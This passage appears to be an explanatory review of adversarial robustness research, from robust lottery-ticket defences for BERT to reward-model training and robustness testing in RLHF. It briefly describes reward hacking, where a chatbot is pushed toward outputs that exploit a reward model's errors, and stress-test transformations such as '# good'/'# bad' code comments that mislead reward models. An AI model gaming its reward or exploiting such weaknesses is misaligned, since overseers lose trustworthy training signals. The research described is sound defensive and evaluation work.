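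In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested the method again later that year and found a narrower advantage. The robust ticket still did well on IMDB, with 58.6% against 49.6% for InfoBERT. It fell slightly behind FreeLB on SST-2 (28.6% against 29.4%) and PGD on AG News (35.2% against 36.8%). Under TextBugger, it trailed the same defences by about 7 points on both datasets. Zheng co-led this study too, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the weaker results. The rival defences may have benefited from longer training, since Xi and colleagues trained them for ten epochs.

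The re-run also bears on the robust hypothesis's claim that tickets speed up training. Once found, a robust ticket converges faster than full BERT. But with the search included, Xi and colleagues measured its speed at 0.4 times that of PGD, while ordinary fine-tuning was 6.8 to 10.1 times as fast as PGD. A robust ticket therefore took roughly 17 to 25 times as long as fine-tuning. Its sparsity saves storage but not computation, because the removed weights are scattered through the network.

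### Structure or starting weights?

A ticket consists of a structure (which weights remain) and the pre-trained values those weights start from. To separate the effects of the two, Zheng and colleagues kept the structure but gave the remaining weights random starting values. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks fell to 0.2% on IMDB, 0.4% on AG News and 2.1% on SST-2, so the structure alone is evidently not enough for robustness.

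For the opposite test, they kept the full network, left the ticket's weights at their pre-trained values, and gave new random values to the weights that would normally have been removed. On SST-2 this model scored 15.7% after the usual three epochs of fine-tuning and 27.5% after ten, compared with 26.7% for the ticket. The 0.8-point difference is about seven of the 872 test sentences, so it is best read as a tie. The full network also had higher clean accuracy, 91.9% compared with 90.9%.

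On SST-2, erasing the weights' pre-trained values was enough to make BERT more robust, without removing the weights themselves. This supports Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that some of what BERT learns in pre-training makes it easier to attack. But the test lacks a control: ordinary BERT fine-tuned for ten epochs. In two of the group's other 2022 studies, undefended BERT trained for ten epochs scored 10.8% and 17.9% on SST-2, well above the 5.0% here after three. Longer training could account for part of the rise to 27.5%.

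On the other datasets, the full network with its non-ticket weights re-initialised did worse than the ticket. It reached only 18.6% on IMDB even after ten epochs, against the ticket's 55.6%, and 24.6% on AG News, against 28.5%. Xi and colleagues repeated the test with their own tickets, which remove whole components rather than single weights, and found no tie even on SST-2. Their full network scored 20.0% there, against 28.8% for the ticket and 17.9% for undefended BERT. On IMDB it scored 4.0%, worse than undefended BERT. The pre-trained values are necessary in all these experiments, but how much removing the other weights helps depends on the dataset, and neither study explains why it helps so much on IMDB.

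### Why the two defences cannot be ranked

The Flooding-X and robust tickets papers appeared at the same conference and share five authors, but neither tested the other's method. In the scores each paper reports under TextFooler, robust tickets do better on IMDB (55.6% against 40.5%), while Flooding-X does better on SST-2 (34.9% against 26.7%) and AG News (42.4% against 28.5%).

These comparisons mean little because the papers report different results even for undefended BERT. The table shows its accuracy under TextFooler in three of the group's 2022 studies.

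| Study | Epochs of fine-tuning | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, robust tickets | 3 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Flooding-X | 10 | 24.5 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Xi and colleagues, early-bird tickets | 10 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 |

On IMDB and SST-2, undefended BERT scored about twice as high in the Flooding-X study as in the robust-ticket study. Training length may explain some of this gap but not all of it, because BERT was trained for ten epochs in both the Flooding-X and early-bird studies, yet did much better on IMDB in one and on SST-2 in the other. The attacks also used different samples, with 500 IMDB reviews for robust tickets and 800 for Flooding-X, but chance alone should not produce a 12-point difference between samples of this size. Unreported differences in the attack settings may also contribute.

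Subtracting each paper's baseline would not solve the problem, because a weaker attack in one study would raise every model's score there, but not necessarily by the same amount. A fair ranking would need both defences trained with the same code and attacked on the same texts under the same limits.

Zhang had co-authored a benchmark built for this purpose a year earlier. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Fudan and the University of California, Los Angeles, compared eleven defences, ten existing and one of their own, under four limits on the attacker. An altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. The attacker could consider at most 50 substitutes for each word, change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and query the model at most 50 times per word of text. Without such limits,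 some attacks may rewrite a whole sentence to force an error.

Their experiments show that comparisons between defences can easily mislead. SAFER, a defence that combines predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text, scored 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News when it averaged the model's scores, but 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack program, which relies on small changes in the model's scores that a near-unanimous vote doesn't reveal. An attack designed for votes might do much better. With averaging, SAFER's result also rose from 31.8% to 46.6% when the defender had the attacker's list of synonyms, which no real defender could count on having.

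From the benchmark, Li and colleagues also developed a stronger baseline, FreeLB++, which removes the usual bound on the size of FreeLB's perturbations and lets the search take more steps. These changes raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 51.5% on AG News and from 29.4% to 45.3% on IMDB. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly below plain FreeLB.

Neither the Flooding-X paper nor the robust-ticket paper compares its method with FreeLB++ or reports using the benchmark's four limits. Zheng and colleagues cite the benchmark but ran the attacks with a software library's default settings. According to their appendix, the search for robust tickets places no bound on its perturbations, the same change that greatly improved FreeLB. Some of the tickets' lead over FreeLB may therefore come from a stronger adversarial search and not from removing weights, and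 FreeLB++ would have been the natural control for this.

Lottery ticket research in general has a similar problem. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different Liu and Zhang) lists the lack of an agreed experimental setting among the field's open difficulties.

### Cheaper successors

Xi and colleagues wanted to avoid the long search, which was the main practical obstacle. They gave each of BERT's attention heads and intermediate neurons a trainable importance score and trained the scores together with the weights, using adversarial training and a penalty that pushed the scores toward zero. The set of components that would survive pruning stabilized after 0.15 to 0.3 of an epoch, long before the weights converged.

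Their method checks this set every 0.05 epochs and stops searching once it has barely changed five times in a row. It then removes a sixth of the attention heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes normally. Removing whole heads and neurons also reduces the computation the network needs. Including the search, training was 7.0 to 13.7 times as fast as PGD on the three main datasets, and slightly faster than ordinary fine-tuning of the full BERT.

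These early-bird tickets reached 63.8% under TextFooler on IMDB and 41.0% on AG News, the best scores in the study. On SST-2 they scored 28.8%, just behind FreeLB. Random pruning to the same size left only 6.2% on IMDB, so the choice of components mattered. Robustness rose at first as Xi and colleagues removed more of the network, then dropped sharply, so the tickets cannot be very small.

Another follow-up, *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022), froze a fine-tuned BERT and trained only a set of extra vectors fed into its layers alongside the text. These vectors contain 9.9 million parameters, 9.1% as many as full adversarial training adjusts. To protect clean accuracy, the training compares the gradient for a perturbed text with the gradient for the original, much as gradient accordance does for batches in Flooding-X. If learning the perturbed text would raise the loss on the original,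 the method uses the previous, milder perturbation instead. On SST-2, this rule raised clean accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6% but lowered accuracy under TextFooler attacks by 0.7 points.

PlugAT raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.2% to 36.1% on IMDB and from 4.9% to 20.8% on SST-2. The PlugAT paper cites robust tickets but leaves them out of its results. A rough comparison is still possible on IMDB, where robust tickets had reached 55.6%, because both papers report identical scores for undefended BERT, FreeLB and InfoBERT, even in the average number of queries. (One paper describes a sample of 1,000 reviews and the other 500, so at least one description doesn't fit these shared scores.) PlugAT's advantage is that a company could easily add it to a model already in use.

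Robust tickets and early-bird tickets both need a new adversarial search for each task. *ORTicket* (2024), also from the Fudan group, instead searches for one robust subnetwork using BERT's pre-training task of predicting missing words, then fine-tunes it for each new task. It reported robustness comparable to that of other defences while avoiding repeated adversarial training.

Xi and colleagues cite two studies by other groups that found similar subnetworks outside language. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reported robust tickets emerging early in the training of image models, and Fu and colleagues (2021) found robust subnetworks in networks whose weights were still random. The second result is compatible with the collapse of BERT's tickets after random re-initialisation, because Fu and colleagues selected subnetworks to suit the random weights already in place, whereas Zheng and colleagues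 selected theirs to suit BERT's trained weights and then replaced those weights.

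## From classifiers to reward models (2023–2026)

By 2023, much of the field had moved from fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT to large language models that follow written instructions. The Fudan group began by running its existing tests on one of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) applied 66 TextFlint transformations to 21 datasets with about 116,000 test samples. Zhang is ninth of the paper's ten authors.

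The team tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it for these tasks, using prompts with up to nine worked examples. For each dataset, they averaged the results of the three best prompts. The table compares GPT-3.5, given three examples, with fine-tuned BERT. Each cell shows the score before and after the transformation.

| Task and measure | Transformation | GPT-3.5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, F1 | AddSentDiverse: add a distracting sentence | 89.6 → 68.0 | 87.1 → 32.5 |
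| Aspect sentiment, accuracy | RevTgt: reverse the opinion of the target | 92.5 → 70.7 | 90.3 → 64.7 (with aspect) |
| Inference, accuracy | NumWord: require reasoning about numbers | 71.6 → 46.5 | 83.1 → 49.4 |
| Inference, accuracy | AddSent: add an irrelevant sentence | 72.1 → 41.0 | 84.4 → 55.3 |
| Name recognition, F1 | CrossCategory: swap in a name of another type | 57.6 → 30.9 | 91.4 → 44.4 |

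GPT-3.5 was much more robust than BERT to distracting sentences in reading comprehension, but not more robust overall. Its robustness also depended on the prompt. On RevTgt it scored 54.6 without worked examples and 70.7 with three.

According to the abstract, GPT-3.5's average performance drops by up to 35.74% in inference. That matches a fall of 35.74 points, from 73.66 to 37.92, or 49% of the starting score. On another inference dataset, swapping words for their antonyms lowered accuracy even more, from 94.65 to 45.41.

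Some apparent gains are doubtful too. When the team changed the numbers in pairs of paraphrases, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.14% to zero, while GPT-3.5's rose from 67.99% to 97.51%. Chen, Ye and colleagues read this as greater robustness. But the correct answer to every altered pair is "not a paraphrase", so a model that tends to give this answer will score well. The older text-davinci-001 scored 98.42% on the altered pairs but only 53.80% on the full dataset.

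GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models can ignore at least one kind of irrelevant text. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional narratives of varying intensity to academic, financial and medical decisions. Decisions shifted by less than 1% on average in each field, with no significant difference between frontier and open-source models. However, opposite shifts could cancel out in these averages, and emotional appeals are a different test from typos or reversed opinions.

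### How a reward model works and how it can fail

The group next studied the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

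Developers usually build the reward model from the language model itself, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes, by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. If r is that number, the loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which here turns the difference in scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the difference counts.

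A reward model is therefore a classifier that decides which of two answers is better, and it can fail in the same ways as a fine-tuned BERT:

- It can learn shortcuts. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) give the example of length. If people more often prefer the longer answer, the model may learn to reward length itself.
- Its labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73%. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that noise in fine-tuning data can reinforce brittle links between inputs and outputs.
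- It meets unfamiliar inputs. As training changes the chatbot, its answers grow less like those that people originally compared.

These errors matter more in a reward model than in a review classifier because the chatbot is trained to produce responses that score highly. If nonsense scores well, training can push the chatbot toward nonsense, a failure known as reward hacking. Training can thus exploit the reward model's errors much as an attack program would, although nobody intends an attack.

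### Secrets of RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) was mainly about PPO. It also described a standard safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward as the chatbot's outputs diverge from the original model's. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and helps keep the chatbot's answers within the range that the reward model can score reliably.

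Part II studied the reward model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wanted to find bad labels without paying people to check them all. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same human comparisons from Anthropic, shuffling the data differently for each. For every pair of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models. They called this average the preference strength.

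The average was negative in about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on the whole preferred the answer that people had rejected. One such pair, about studying for a test, had a strength of −5.86. A pair with two similar replies to a request for a running routine had a strength of 0.0027. For a request for a singer's home address, the preference for refusing over supplying one had a strength of 9.16.

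To check the measure, the team asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. The team also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

The vote has a built-in bias, however, because the ten models share their data and design and may all reject a correct but unusual preference. GPT-4's agreement makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out, since GPT-4 may share the majority's preferences.

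Wang, Zheng and colleagues then tried three remedies. The simplest was to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest strength, which made harmful training data useful.

Label smoothing instead treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing parameter α, the loss becomes

L = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the chosen answer is better. If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest at p = 0.9, when the scores differ by about 2.2. A larger gap raises the loss again, so the model gains nothing from growing ever more confident. This also helped with the strongest pairs, where ordinary training drove the loss quickly to zero and the model learned only surface patterns.

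The third remedy, an adaptive margin, is meant to produce a bigger gap between the scores when the preference is strong. The printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. The intended loss is presumably −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin). With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 then gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training still pushes the scores further apart.

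Whether these remedies improve accuracy depends on the validation labels. On the original validation set, the ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin scored higher than the models trained with flipped or smoothed labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the noise, because the models with flipped or smoothed labels did better overall when the evaluation also included validation sets that GPT-4 had labelled or confirmed.

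The corrected models also made PPO more stable. Without the KL penalty, chatbots trained on the other two reward models drifted rapidly from their starting point late in training, while those trained on the corrected models drifted steadily. GPT-4 judged the final chatbots clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

### Reward models for unfamiliar answers

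Part II also tried to help reward models judge answers unlike those in their training data. One approach, contrastive learning, adds a second loss that pulls together two slightly different internal representations of the same text and pushes apart those of different texts. The team produced the two representations by running the text through the model twice with dropout. Chatbots trained with these reward models were slightly better than the baseline.

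The other approach, MetaRM, uses new answers from the chatbot without asking anyone to label them. Each update has four steps:

1. Measure how far apart the reward model's scores are for several new answers to the same prompt.
2. Move the weights temporarily in the direction that spreads those scores out.
3. Compute the usual loss on the old human comparisons with these temporary weights.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights.

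The aim is a model that can tell new answers apart while still ranking the old ones correctly. The spread of scores doesn't show which new answer is better, so the model has to learn the order from the old comparisons. The team repeated the process as the chatbot changed. In human evaluations of harmlessness, the chatbot's win rate against the initial model rose from 48% in the first round to 72% in the third, then fell to 68% in the fourth.

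A few months earlier, the group had tackled uneven performance from the chatbot's side. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that PPO favours easy prompts, where it can raise the reward quickly, and neglects hard ones. Their method trains a classifier to split the data into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The chatbot then learns to maximise

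average reward − β × variance of the reward between groups

where β sets the weight of the second term. If the groups average 4 and 2, for example, the variance is 1, while two groups averaging 3 would have the same overall reward and no penalty. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to the easy group and leaves the chatbot more freedom on the hard one.

The table gives human judgements of both methods as percentages of wins, ties and losses. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

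| Method | Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRM, best round | PPO | 58 / 24 / 18 | 67 / 28 / 5 | 54 / 19 / 27 |
| Group invariant learning | PPO | 66 / 26 / 8 | 38 / 53 / 10 | 44 / 25 / 31 |
| Group invariant learning | PPO with KL penalty | 39 / 36 / 26 | 29 / 61 / 11 | 37 / 43 / 20 |
| Group invariant learning | DPO | 31 / 43 / 27 | 30 / 56 / 13 | 32 / 46 / 22 |

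Group invariant learning looks much stronger against plain PPO than against PPO with the usual KL penalty, which is the fairer baseline. Its lead over DPO on harmlessness is only four points, and GPT-4 scored that comparison as a tie. MetaRM's results come from its best round, which favours it, and the dialogue tests used only 100 prompts each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list "incomplete and less rigorous evaluation" among the limitations of Part II.

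The group later built a broader test of reward models, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 49 real-world scenarios. It tests both pairwise comparisons and best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. The group reported that scores on RMB correlate positively with how well a reward model works in alignment. RMB appeared at ICLR in 2025, and later reward-model research, such as *CDRRM* (2026), cites it.

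### How much came from the earlier work

Zheng, Gui, Zhang and Huang co-authored both 2022 defence papers, the group invariant learning paper, Part II and RMB. Zheng, Gui and Zhang are corresponding authors on Part II, which also lists Hikvision, the company involved in Flooding-X. The same people therefore moved from one subject to the other, but this doesn't show that they took their methods with them.

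Citations support a narrower link between the earlier robustness work and the later papers. The GPT-3.5 study uses TextFlint directly. Neither Part II nor the main text of the group invariant learning paper cites the TextFlint, Flooding-X or robust-ticket papers. But where Part II proposes correcting and smoothing doubtful labels, it cites another of the group's papers, *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, which builds on the earlier defences.

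In that paper, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) asked which training examples make BERT robust. They perturbed each example throughout training and recorded the mean and standard deviation of its loss. Some examples became harder to attack even without adversarial training. On SST-2, a model trained only on the most robust half scored 23.9% under the TextFooler attack, compared with 6.1% for one trained on all the data and 4.7% for one trained on the least robust half.

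BERT also overfitted the robust examples quickly, learning their simple patterns before their more robust features. To slow this down, Zheng, Xi and colleagues applied Flooding only to the robust half, citing Flooding-X for the formula, and accuracy under attack rose to 46.0%. Label smoothing on the same half gave 41.4%, while Flooding on the least robust half gave only 11.9%. Qin Liu, who led Flooding-X, is the third author, and the paper compares its method with other defences, including robust tickets.

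Part II follows much the same plan. It computes a mean and standard deviation for each training example, but across ten models instead of across epochs. It sorts the examples into three kinds, trains a new model on each slice, and uses label smoothing to stop the model from overfitting the easy ones. It also repeats a sentence from the 2023 paper word for word, introducing label smoothing as "another widely known technique to mitigate the overfitting problem". This is good evidence that the group adapted its analysis of robust training data for reward models. Part II doesn't use Flooding itself, but Flooding-X contributed indirectly through the idea of limiting how far the loss falls.

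Other similarities are weaker evidence. The analysis of MetaRM contains a product of two gradients, similar to gradient accordance in Flooding-X. But such a product appears whenever someone approximates a loss after a small step along another gradient, so the group could have arrived at it without drawing on Flooding-X. Zheng, Shen and colleagues compare the alternating updates of group invariant learning to adversarial training, but credit the method to other groups' earlier research on invariant learning. Nothing in Part II resembles the pruning used to find robust tickets.

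In Part II, Zhang and 26 coauthors state their motivation as "the pursuit of a more robust reward model". They add that few researchers had studied the subject in language models and that inventing new methods was not their main goal. Robustness therefore remained an explicit aim, but the statement is the whole team's and doesn't mention the work on BERT.

### Testing reward models on reworded text

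Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, combined the two subjects most directly. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. Some transformations paraphrase the text or add typos. Others apply only to certain kinds of question. For coding questions, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

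They tested ten leading reward models, including three that use a language model to compare the answers in words. All kinds were brittle, and some fell below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Formatting offered a shortcut on the mathematics questions, because in RewardBench the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, while the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

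Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The table shows the accuracy of this model and of one trained in the standard way, before and after the transformations.

| Category | Standard model | Model trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
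| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The new model lost less accuracy than the standard model in every category, and much of the improvement came on transformations it had not trained on. But it was less accurate before the transformations in every category. On safety it was still less accurate after them, so the smaller loss had no practical benefit there. It did better when used to train chatbots, whose outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those of chatbots trained with the standard reward model.

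Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used it to compare a new training method, CROME, with two others on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen.

reWordBench closely resembles TextFlint, but Wu and colleagues do not mention TextFlint when they describe how they built the benchmark. They credit most of their everyday transformations, such as typos and back-translation, to TextAttack, the toolkit on which TextFlint's attacks were also based. They took others from CheckList and StressTest, two earlier methods for testing language models.
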